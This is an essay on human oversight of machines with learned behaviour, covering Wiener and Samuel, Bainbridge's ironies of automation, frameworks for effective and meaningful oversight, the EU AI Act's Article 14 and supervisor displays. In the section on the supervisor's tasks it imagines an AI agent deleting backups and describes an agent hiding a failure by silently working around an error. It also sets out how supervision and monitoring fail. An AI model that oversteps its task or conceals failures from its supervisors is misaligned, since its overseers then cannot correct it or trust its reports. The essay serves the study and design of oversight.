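# Human supervision of machines that learn their own behaviour: what a supervisor needs in order to intervene

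## What does supervising a machine that learned its behaviour involve?

In human supervision of automation, a machine does the work while a person, the supervisor, watches it and is ready to intervene when its behaviour is wrong or dangerous. Intervention may mean stopping the machine, overriding one of its decisions, correcting it, restricting what it can do, or having it retrained. People have supervised machines this way in process plants and aircraft for decades, but most of those machines follow rules that an engineer wrote. Other machines have learned behaviour, which they acquired from data or experience, as a language model acquires its abilities from text. These include AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. A user who clicks "allow" before an agent runs a command is also a supervisor.

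### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, described the central difficulty in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), when learning machines could do little more than play board games. He disputed a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine can produce only what people put into it and that people can therefore always interfere with a machine they built.

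Wiener's counterexample was checkers. The simplest game-playing machine gives each of several factors (pieces gained or lost, mobility, command of the board) a numerical weight and plays the move with the highest total. In the linear case, a move's score is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f measures a factor and each w is its weight. People choose the factors, but a learning machine sets the weights itself. Between games, it goes back over the record, works out which weights would have corresponded best to the games that ended in a win, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that such machines could beat the person who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours, and that people who had played them found originality in their tactics and even in the weighting of their strategy.

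Wiener conceded that people may, in principle, eventually understand any machine they build. But a machine that works much faster than a person can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism then comes too late to prevent harm. He compared this to driving a car that hits a wall before the driver reacts to what he sees.

Wiener wrote that human action is feedback action, meaning that people steer by what they perceive of the results. A person with a control that can change a machine's course therefore also needs the information to use it. Wiener drew a comparison from neurology. Unlike a paralysed patient, who cannot move his muscles, a patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he receives no signals from them about his position. A supervisor who has a working off switch but does not know when to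 press it has a similar problem.

Wiener's own examples show that speed is only part of this. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner had enough time to switch the factory off, but he didn't know the bottles weren't selling. A supervisor can therefore lack time, information or both, and a faster switch helps only with a lack of time. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it is running, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

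The argument is still used. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), the concluding chapter of a book on AI in education, describes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's return to it and adds that the gap in speed keeps growing, because machines get faster while people stay roughly the same.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose own program had learned to play checkers, replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives his argument that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to show, he argued, are those the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer also specified. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes his central claim that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in".

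Samuel is right that his program had no will, and parts of Wiener's paper gave him reason to say so. Wiener likened intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up directing their Roman masters, and he took seriously the novelist Samuel Butler's prophecy that machines would come to dominate mankind. But Wiener's argument about time and information doesn't depend on either idea, and it applies even to the bottle factory, which has no intentions towards its owner.

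Samuel and Wiener disagreed less about who is to blame than their tone suggests. Samuel (1981), commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, still complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". But Wiener also saw the danger as a human failing. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report, he called it "essentially intellectual laziness".

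Samuel wrongly equates what someone put into a machine with what that person knows about it. The best evidence against this is in his own paper on the checkers program. Samuel supplied the rules, some indication of the direction to aim in, and a list of factors that he thought might matter. The list had overlaps and gaps, and the weight of each factor, and even whether it should count for or against a move, was, in his words, "unknown and unspecified". After eight or ten hours of machine play, the program had learned to play better than Samuel. Everything in the result derived from what he had supplied, but he could not have written down the weights beforehand. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) remarked that the saying that a computer does only what it is programmed to do had begun to become less convincing now that computers played checkers and proved elementary theorems. An article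 in Creative Computing (1977) made the distinction more exactly, stating that a program gives a computer whatever capacity it has to learn, but that it is wrong to conclude from this that the programmer can accurately predict what the computer will do.

Wiener also overreached when he wrote that the checkers machines "escape from the completely effective control" of the man who made them. Samuel could presumably switch his off whenever he liked, but he could no longer predict what it would do next. That does no harm in a game of checkers, but it becomes a problem when a bad move does real damage and somebody has to recognise it as bad before it takes effect.

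### Supervisory control

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, with particular attention to what they called human supervisory control of semi-autonomous systems. Under supervisory control, a device with its own sensors, actuators and computer decides and acts by itself for short periods under restricted conditions. A person monitors it by collecting and interpreting signs of what it is doing and whether it is going wrong, and from time to time operates it directly or reprograms it.

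A manipulator system called SUPERMAN is an easy case of supervision. Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes how the operator dealt with the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine with the well-defined subtasks. One example program took a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it through 180 degrees and pulled. If the resisting force exceeded a set value, the nut was still on the thread, and the arm repeated these steps. An operator who saw the arm turning for too long could find the line of the program that held the value and change it. A STOP button halted everything until the operator signalled otherwise. Pulling the control stick gave the operator direct control, but even in this simple system the handover from machine to human was a small problem, because the stick and the arm might be in different positions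 and the system had to reconcile them first.

A supervisor may approve each action before the machine takes it, or may watch the machine and step in when necessary. If the supervisor stops paying attention, a machine that needs approval waits, while one that is merely watched keeps working. Requiring approval thus deals with Wiener's mismatch of speeds, but it slows the machine to the pace of a person reading requests. It does little about the other problem he raised, the supervisor's lack of understanding, because a user who cannot tell what a command will do to a file system does not find out by being asked to permit it.

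### What learning changes

When a machine has learned its behaviour, its supervisor has no line of code or other document that settles whether it is supposed to do what it is doing. The closest thing in a checkers program that learned to play is its list of weights. Anyone can read the weight for mobility, but no entry in the list shows when the program will give up a piece for position. A large neural network has billions of weights, and few of them correspond to anything people have a word for.

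The machine's competence is also uneven, in ways an observer may not guess. Wiener noted that checkers machines good enough to beat their programmers were clumsy in the end game. Most of them used the same strategy at every stage, which suited a full board but not one with few pieces left, where the problem is to get into position and direct attack matters less.

Strong play elsewhere can hide such a gap even from people who study the record. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* shows that Samuel's program made a terrible blunder late in a well-known game against a player named Nealey. The move weakened the back row and gave Nealey the chance of a king and a draw, but he missed it and the program won. One annotation calls the same move a masterstroke that makes the program's win certain, and according to *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* nobody had pointed out the error in print before. Winning a game is therefore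 poor evidence that all the program's moves were sound.

Behaviour under new conditions is also hard to predict. Weights that fit past games don't indicate where they stop being reliable, and a program adds up its factors in an unfamiliar position just as it does in a familiar one, with no outward sign of difficulty. Wiener's gravest example was a machine that learns to conduct a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably kill everyone. If the scoring of the games differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win a real war on points while the country was destroyed. The games might never reveal this mismatch, because the only success anyone could observe in them is a win on points.

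A supervisor who has watched a machine for some time builds up a mental model of what it does and where it succeeds and fails. How long that mental model stays accurate depends on what happens to the machine after deployment.

If a machine no longer learns while it is in use, a supervisor's understanding of it does not go out of date by itself. A checkers program that plays a tournament with its learning switched off has the same weights in the last round as in the first. An opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use the trick again, and a supervisor who has found a weakness knows where to look. The supervisor's understanding can still fail when the program meets a position it has not met before.

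When a new version replaces an old one, the change at least happens at a definite moment, so somebody can announce it. Wiener's game-playing machine, which pauses between games to revise its weights, amounts to a series of versions. He observed that tricks which would have defeated it earlier may now fail. A supervisor should also expect that a new version may mishandle something the old one did reliably.

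A system that keeps learning or remembering while it works offers no such moment. For example, an AI agent may keep notes on past jobs and read them before starting the next. Something it noted on Wednesday may make it behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday, even if the underlying language model is the same. New versions and stored notes are both forms of adaptation, which means change in a system's behaviour after people have put it to work, but a supervisor who checks only the version number will miss the notes.

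### Bainbridge's ironies

All this makes the supervisor's job harder than it was with machines that follow written rules, and by the early 1980s there were already good grounds for doubting that people could do the easier job. Bainbridge (1983) set them out in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks. She argued that designers who think operators unreliable automate what they can and leave the operators an arbitrary collection of other tasks, including watching the automatic system and taking over from it. She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and the operator needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. It also requires a feel for the current state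 of the plant, which manual operators acquired by coming in a quarter to half an hour before their shift. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also pointed out that the systems that fail least give operators the least practice, and so may need the greatest investment in operator training.

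Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment of its own, and the vigilance finding it relies on does not fully apply to AI agents. That finding concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas an agent may produce a busy stream of text. The point about skill applies better. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates it, saying that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to office work that AI agents do under a human monitor. The resemblance is clear enough, but the post is commentary without measurements.

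Learning makes Bainbridge's "impossible task" worse in one respect. She had in mind decisions that somebody could fully specify, so even though the operator could not keep up with the rules, an engineer could go through them afterwards. Her remedy also relied on those rules. Where a person must follow the details, she recommended that the computer decide by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. An engineer who writes the rules can make that choice directly, but someone who trains a system chooses only the data and the scoring, and has much less control over the method it learns.

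### The supervisor's tasks

Supervision consists of five tasks, each of which depends on the one before: noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and checking the effect. In an imaginary example, an AI agent told to free disk space on a company's server starts deleting backups.

A supervisor has to notice the deletion, which may be one line in a log of several hundred and may not look alarming. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is out of hand, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An agent can hide a failure from its supervisor in a similar way when it works around an error message without mentioning it.

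The supervisor next has to understand why the agent acted as it did. The backups may be redundant copies, in which case the agent is doing its job well, or the agent may have treated "old" as meaning "unneeded". The log entry is the same either way, so a supervisor who skips this task will sometimes stop a machine that was right.

The supervisor then decides whether to halt the agent, let it finish, or confine it to one folder. Halting is not always the cautious choice, because a half-finished reorganisation of a server may be worse than either the old state or the new one. Bainbridge distinguished processes that an operator can shut down simply and cheaply from those, such as an aircraft in flight, that somebody has to stabilise.

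To act, the supervisor needs a control that works and enough time to use it. Bainbridge gave the human no role in responding to failures that develop within a few seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor. Such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, and it should not be built if nobody can supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Supervisors can easily overlook checking whether an intervention worked. Bainbridge noted that when an out-of-practice operator takes over a process, it may swing back and forth around its target, and the operator cannot easily tell whether the readings result from a fault in the plant or from his own misjudged correction. The agent's supervisor faces a similar doubt. The deletions may have stopped because the intervention worked or because the agent had already reached the end of its list. Even if the intervention worked, it only ended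 this run. The supervisor would have to test the agent or resume watching it to find out whether it will treat old files the same way next week.

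## When is an intervention meaningful?

A hospital can appoint a doctor to review an AI tool's findings, give her a button to reject them, and still be no safer than without her. Laws and policies that require a person to supervise an AI system, usually under the name "human oversight", therefore often add that the oversight must be "effective" or "meaningful". These words are not much use until someone specifies what a supervisor needs for oversight to qualify.

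### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of supervision to be reducing risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She has causal power if she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. She has epistemic access if she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each action open to her would lead to. She has self-control if she can decide on any of those actions and carry out her decision. She has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk, with proper regard for the other interests at stake.

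Wiener's argument about the off switch concerned causal power and epistemic access. He also stressed time, which Sterz and colleagues cover under these two conditions rather than as a separate one. In their account, time pressure weakens epistemic access, and it destroys causal power when the chance to override lasts only a split second.

Each condition can fail separately, as a medical example shows. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score. Suppose the tool gives a low score to a scan that shows a small bleed, and a radiologist is responsible for catching such mistakes.

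She lacks causal power if she sees the bleed and enters a correction, but the emergency department's software sorts patients by the tool's score and nobody there reads corrections until the next morning. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, because the supervisor only seems to influence the system. A broken stop button is another example. She still has causal power if she can halt the queue but would rather not because she dislikes the delay.

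Even if her corrections take effect at once, she lacks epistemic access if her screen shows the score without the scan, or if nobody has told her that the tool tends to miss small bleeds. She needs enough information, in a form she can use in the time she has, to suspect that the score is wrong, but she doesn't need to know how the tool arrived at it.

Suppose instead that the controls and the screen are both good, but she is near the end of a double shift and has looked at several hundred normal scans. She looks at the bleed without noticing it. She has lost self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense, which has little to do with weakness of character. Their example is the supervisor of a fleet of autonomous vehicles whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. They count some very fast reactions as self-controlled, such as when a worker realises that a robot is about to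 injure someone and slams the stop button.

Even a rested and well-informed supervisor can lack fitting intentions. The radiologist sees the bleed, but her department counts scans per hour and demands a written report on every override, so she lets the score stand. Sterz and colleagues warn that accountability can backfire in this way when supervisors expect to have trouble justifying an override. They also imagine a worse case, in which a racist with power, knowledge and self-control supervises a university's admissions system and deliberately does harm by overriding it when it ranks people of colour highly.

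The patient's bleed goes untreated in all four versions, and in three of them the hospital's log records that a radiologist reviewed the scan and accepted the score. Depending on the version, the hospital might have to change how the software sorts patients, redesign the screen, shorten the shifts or stop rewarding speed, but the log doesn't show which.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much is enough in a given setting. They defend this vagueness as deliberate, since a factory robot may need a stop button while the supervisor of an admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard its advice. That is reasonable, but it makes the four conditions more useful for explaining why supervision failed than for certifying that it will work.

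### What supervision should achieve

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned people to the role and trained them for it. A user at home who approves an AI agent's commands in a dialogue box is a doubtful case, because no organisation assigned him the role or trained him for it.

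The definition also measures effectiveness differently. Sterz and colleagues ask whether the supervisor is in a position to reduce risk, while Gaube and colleagues ask whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. A radiologist who meets all four conditions may still miss a bleed that hardly anyone could see. Harm may also fall because the manufacturer improved the tool, without any contribution from the radiologist. Anyone who wants to credit the supervisor has to compare results with and without her.

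Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways in which supervision can reduce harm. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, if the system cannot process a blurred scan, the radiologist reads it herself. To take over, she needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and being able to predict what will happen next.

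Detecting errors is harder because the tool may give a wrong answer without any warning. The radiologist has to find the mistake and decide whether to override the tool. The most demanding aim is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where the person and the machine together perform better than either does alone. To achieve this, she must also leave the tool's correct answers unchanged.

Some invented numbers show why that is so demanding. Suppose the tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. The radiologist corrects 30 of the 50 errors, which sounds impressive, but she also overrides 40 of the 950 correct answers. The hospital now has 60 wrong answers instead of 50. In general, if e is the tool's error rate, d the share of its errors that she corrects and f the share of its correct answers that she spoils, her work lowers the number of errors only if

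e × d > (1 − e) × f.

With an error rate of 5 percent and a correction rate of 60 percent, she may wrongly change at most about 3.2 percent of the correct answers. If the manufacturer cuts the error rate to 1 percent and she still corrects 60 percent of the errors, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent. So a more accurate tool leaves its supervisor less room for mistaken interventions. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they are not in medicine. A missed bleed may kill the patient, while a false alarm may only require a second look, so a hospital may sensibly accept many false alarms to avoid one missed bleed.

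Gaube and colleagues also divide supervision into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when the radiologist corrects a report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people review results over days or weeks and change the system or the way it is used. For example, a clinical safety officer might notice the tool's accuracy drifting, and a developer might then retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, as when a compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining.

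The layers matter for the four conditions because causal power depends on the risk. The radiologist can save this morning's patient but has to leave retraining the tool to the developer, who learns about the patient too late to help. Gaube and colleagues therefore want supervisors to pass on risks that they cannot deal with themselves. One person may work in two layers, as when a radiologist overrides a score and also reports a pattern of similar errors. However, adding people can make responsibility diffuse, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found between two formally appointed supervisors when they applied their framework to a hiring system. They also accept that people may be unable to oversee many interacting AI agents in real time, and may need to set limits on such systems before deployment.

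### Tracking and tracing

An older, philosophical account centres on control that people exercise beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took up the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans must keep such control, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. The paper starts from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone who acts because of a potent drug or a phobia may cause an event without controlling it in this sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to decisions in which a machine is part of the process, and derived two conditions that they consider necessary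 for meaningful control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their notion of responding from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, where it depends on what would happen if the facts were different. If children were present at a military target, the system would register them, and if no children were present, it would not. A good record does not show that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and sorted new ones without error. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Its supervisor could have watched it succeed for months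 without discovering the flaw. Since many learned systems are probabilistic, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Philosophers usually illustrate tracing with a drunk driver, who cannot control his car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. A more complicated case is a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system, which he can override but which normal policy is to defer to in a split-second emergency. He should check before he flies whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he doesn't check and then cannot avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to that omission.

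This account can lead to a different verdict from Sterz and colleagues'. Suppose the hospital removes the radiologist and lets the tool alert the surgeons directly. The designers have built into the tool the reasons doctors would act on, tests under varied conditions confirm that it follows them, and a named team answers for the result. No one supervises the tool in real time, so there is no supervisor who could meet the four conditions. The hospital may still have meaningful control, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to be those of designers, programmers or legislators instead of the operator's.

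The accounts also differ on bad purposes. Sterz and colleagues would call the racist admissions supervisor ineffective because he lacks fitting intentions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. But they also say the system must follow the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and concede that people may disagree about which reasons those are. Someone who thinks racist reasons are never relevant could therefore deny the admissions system meets the tracking condition.

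In a third hypothetical case, the CT tool relies on an irrelevant feature, as the wolf program did, but an alert radiologist who meets all four conditions catches its errors, so her supervision is effective. Whether the system meets the tracking condition depends on where one draws its boundary. The tool alone fails the condition, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count human operators and their interfaces as part of the system, so the tool and the radiologist together may satisfy it.

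The four conditions are more practical for a hospital deciding what to give its radiologist. Tracking is more useful for machines that act too fast for anyone to supervise. As Wiener concluded, people need to be sure of such a machine's purpose before they start it.

### Human control of weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets using sensor data and predefined target characteristics. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The operator thus has causal power when switching the weapon on, but limited knowledge of what it will do. Scholars disagree about whether this can be enough for meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite one who thinks that proper planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures preserves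 such control, and others who insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it begins.

Governments have not settled the question either. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop".

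Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. The expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, but press reports of the outcome mention no agreed standard of human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people. Banning unpredictable weapons would, in effect, make some epistemic access a condition of using force.

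### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is a binding text on human oversight, although its requirements do not apply yet. It covers high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for eight listed areas of use, such as education and the administration of justice. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article lists five things a system must enable its supervisors to do. Sterz and colleagues, working from the text shortly before its adoption, matched these abilities to their own conditions as follows.

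| What the supervisor must be able to do | Conditions it serves |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation | Epistemic access |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Epistemic access and self-control |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
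| (e) Intervene in the operation or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Causal power and self-control |

Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in the Act, because the law deals with people's actions rather than their desires. Sterz and colleagues suggest that the Act's penalties encourage compliance and that automation bias may itself distort a supervisor's intentions. Neither point helps much in the case of the radiologist whose department rewards speed.

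The table also overstates how much the five abilities support self-control. The right to override a score and a button that stops the tool don't help a radiologist who is too tired to notice the bleed. Awareness of automation bias may help a little, but shorter shifts would probably help more, and none of the five abilities concerns working conditions. Article 26 does require deployers, the organisations that use the system, to give supervisors the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input. This omission matters because a radiologist can interpret a score correctly and still be wrong about the patient if the scan belongs to someone else.

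Providers need to enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act puts weaker duties on deployers than on providers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that deployers must appoint competent people, monitor the system and suspend it when risks arise, but have no clear duty to carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies. On that reading, if a manufacturer specified that a second doctor should read every scan with a low score, the hospital would not clearly have to arrange it.

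Article 14 suits AI agents poorly. It covers only high-risk systems, and being an agent does not by itself make a system high-risk. Many agents therefore fall outside it, and it will often not protect a user who approves a coding agent's commands. Where the article does apply, Gardhouse and colleagues object that it assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse what it does. Some actions cannot be reversed. They also argue that emergency switches require someone to anticipate the events that should trigger them. This is true of automatic switches, but a person with a stop button can react to an unforeseen event if she notices it in time.

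The Act entered into force in August 2024, but a 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, including Article 14. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act's treatment of systems that change after deployment raises separate difficulties.

### Two objections

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules like Article 14 can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found little reason to think that people can do what the policies require. Sterz and colleagues summarise the evidence behind this criticism. People miss errors because they rely too much on a machine, or override correct outputs because they trust it too little, and training and other remedies have inconsistent effects. If supervision does not work, requiring it legitimises a flawed system. The authority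 that bought the system can say that a human checks every decision, which gives the public an illusion of control. Green wanted institutions to show that people can oversee a particular system before relying on that oversight.

Sterz and colleagues reply that this is a reason to define effective supervision properly, not to give it up. They point to studies in which human operators did identify the errors of automated systems. An institution can also check the four conditions before it approves a system. It can find out whether corrections reach the emergency department, and slip scans with known bleeds into the radiologist's ordinary work to count how many she catches.

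This answers Green only if someone does the testing and the result can stop the purchase. A hospital that only writes the four conditions into its policy has a more sophisticated excuse for the purchase. The conditions come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that establishing which factors help or hinder each one will take considerable empirical research. Green's demand for evidence first therefore still stands, and the four conditions are most useful as a guide to what the evidence should cover.

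M. C. Elish's objection is that a human supervisor can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the organisation or the designers behind the system. In a 2019 article she called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The hospital's log could easily be used to shift blame in this way, because it shows the radiologist's name beside an accepted score.

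The best reply is that such blame is often mistaken. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to that risk. A radiologist whose corrections nobody reads lacks causal power, whatever her job title. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that responsibility can trace back to someone else. The pilot in their example relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If, through no fault of his own, he cannot do what he ought to do, they or the designers may be responsible.

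Employers and courts may still blame the person whose name is in the log. A hospital might claim to satisfy the tracing condition by pointing to the radiologist, since the condition requires at least one human. Gaube and colleagues recommend clearly defined roles and responsibilities, and methods for evaluating whether the supervision works. For the CT tool, the hospital and the manufacturer could agree before the first scan who is responsible for the kinds of bleed the tool is known to miss, who makes sure that corrections reach the emergency department, and how many scans a radiologist can be required to review in one shift.

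## What information does a supervisor need?

A shipping company that wants to supervise crewless ships from a control room on shore may not know what its supervisors need to see on their screens in order to intervene. Most of the research that could help concerns unmanned vehicles, ships and process plants.

### What, why and what next

In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a supervisor watching a crewless cargo ship perceives that it is turning to starboard and that a ferry is approaching from that side. She comprehends the turn when she realises that the ship is giving way to the ferry. She projects when she foresees that the new course will take the ship safely behind the ferry, but that the ship will then run aground on a sandbank.

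In 2014 Chen and colleagues adapted these levels into the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which specifies what a machine should show the person who works with it. "Agent" here includes robots and planning software of kinds that long predate language models. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the model's three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considers, and level 3 covers its predictions, chances of success and uncertainty. Unlike Endsley's levels, which build on one another, the model's levels are independent, so a display can show a prediction without the reasoning behind it.

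A supervisor needs to know a system's reasons because the same action can be right or wrong depending on what led to it, as with the deleted backups. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that reorders a commander's priorities, which it may do because new intelligence came in or because it misread what the commander wanted. Seeing the reasons also lets a supervisor contribute what she alone knows. If an operator has learned from an intelligence report that a constraint on a plan no longer matters, she can tell the agent to ignore it, but only if she can see that the agent was taking it into account. The displayed reason may not be the real one, which is a separate problem and a serious one for language models.

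Predictions give the supervisor an earlier chance to object. If the screen shows the ship's planned course for the next half hour, she can see a sandbank in its path before the ship has finished turning. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) adds that an automated system should draw people's attention to obstacles as they arise, instead of leaving them to find the obstacles on the display.

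### What a learned system adds

The transparency model already includes the agent's uncertainty. This is not enough when behaviour is learned, because the system's estimate of its own uncertainty usually comes from the same training as the rest of its behaviour. A stated confidence of 90 percent is useful only if the system is right in about nine out of ten such cases, and its developers can check this only on the cases they have. A camera system that learned to recognise vessels from pictures of summer traffic may report 90 percent confidence in winter fog and be wrong half the time. Gaube and colleagues count confidence estimates as useful cues only if they are valid.

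The supervisor therefore needs to know which conditions the system learned from, which for the ship would include the waters, seasons, weather and types of vessel in the training data. She also needs signs that today's conditions are different. Gaube and colleagues mention several: outputs that depart from their expected distribution, outputs that break a rule of the domain, and disagreement with a valid external benchmark. On the ship, the cameras might pick up four vessels in an hour when they usually pick up 30 in this strait, place a vessel on dry land, or show nothing where the radar shows something. The low count might only mean a quiet morning, but the disagreement with the radar is better evidence because the radar does not depend on the cameras' training.

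A supervisor also needs to know the system's known failure patterns. If tests have shown that the cameras tend to miss small wooden boats, the supervisor can watch the radar more closely near fishing harbours. Some evidence suggests that telling people in advance how a system works helps. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect decision aid for a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea. Those who learned from the instructions which features of the task the aid used followed its recommendations more often and performed better. This supports explaining what a system considers, but it is weaker evidence for listing its failures, because following an aid more often is different from recognising when it is wrong.

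Finally, the supervisor needs to know what she can still do and what effect each action would have. Two miles from the ferry, she might slow the ship, order a different turn or steer it herself. At a few hundred metres, a command to stop may have no useful effect because a loaded ship travels a long way before it stops, even though the stop button looks the same as it did at two miles.

Control rooms offered little of this information when Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems for *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (2013). The displays did not meet even the needs of people operating a single vehicle. Cook and Smallman expected future supervisors to watch the goals and progress of whole missions instead of individual vehicles and sensors, and warned that designers tend to keep old displays after the task has changed. They also pointed out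 that adding a second automatic system to monitor the first gives the supervisor one more thing to monitor.

### Information that does not help

Collecting everything on this list would not guarantee that a company avoids losing a ship. For monitoring to succeed, according to Gaube and colleagues, the information has to be available to the supervisor, and she has to detect it and interpret it correctly.

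Suppose the ship's cameras miss a fishing boat that its radar picks up. The radar echo doesn't help the supervisor if it stays in the ship's log or appears only on a colleague's console in another room. To count as available, the information must also reach the supervisor in time to act. If the radar first detects the boat 20 seconds before a collision, even instant transmission is too late.

Even if the echo reaches her screen in time, it may be one grey dot among 200, and she may miss it. Gaube and colleagues attribute failures to detect information to poor interfaces and short display times, as well as to lapses of attention and gaps in training. Or she may see the dot and take it for an echo from the waves, as the last ten such dots were. Her prior beliefs and experience affect this judgement, and so do the consequences she expects from a mistake. If her manager complained about the last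 unnecessary detour, she may be more inclined to decide that the dot is a wave echo.

Improving one of these can make another worse. Adding the missing reading to the display after an accident makes it available but gives the supervisor more to search through. Highlighting the dot would help her detect it, but she would still need a reason to think it was a boat. Gaube and colleagues suggest alerts and prioritisation to help with detection. They suggest clear standards for what counts as problematic behaviour, and feedback on how past cases turned out, to help with interpretation.

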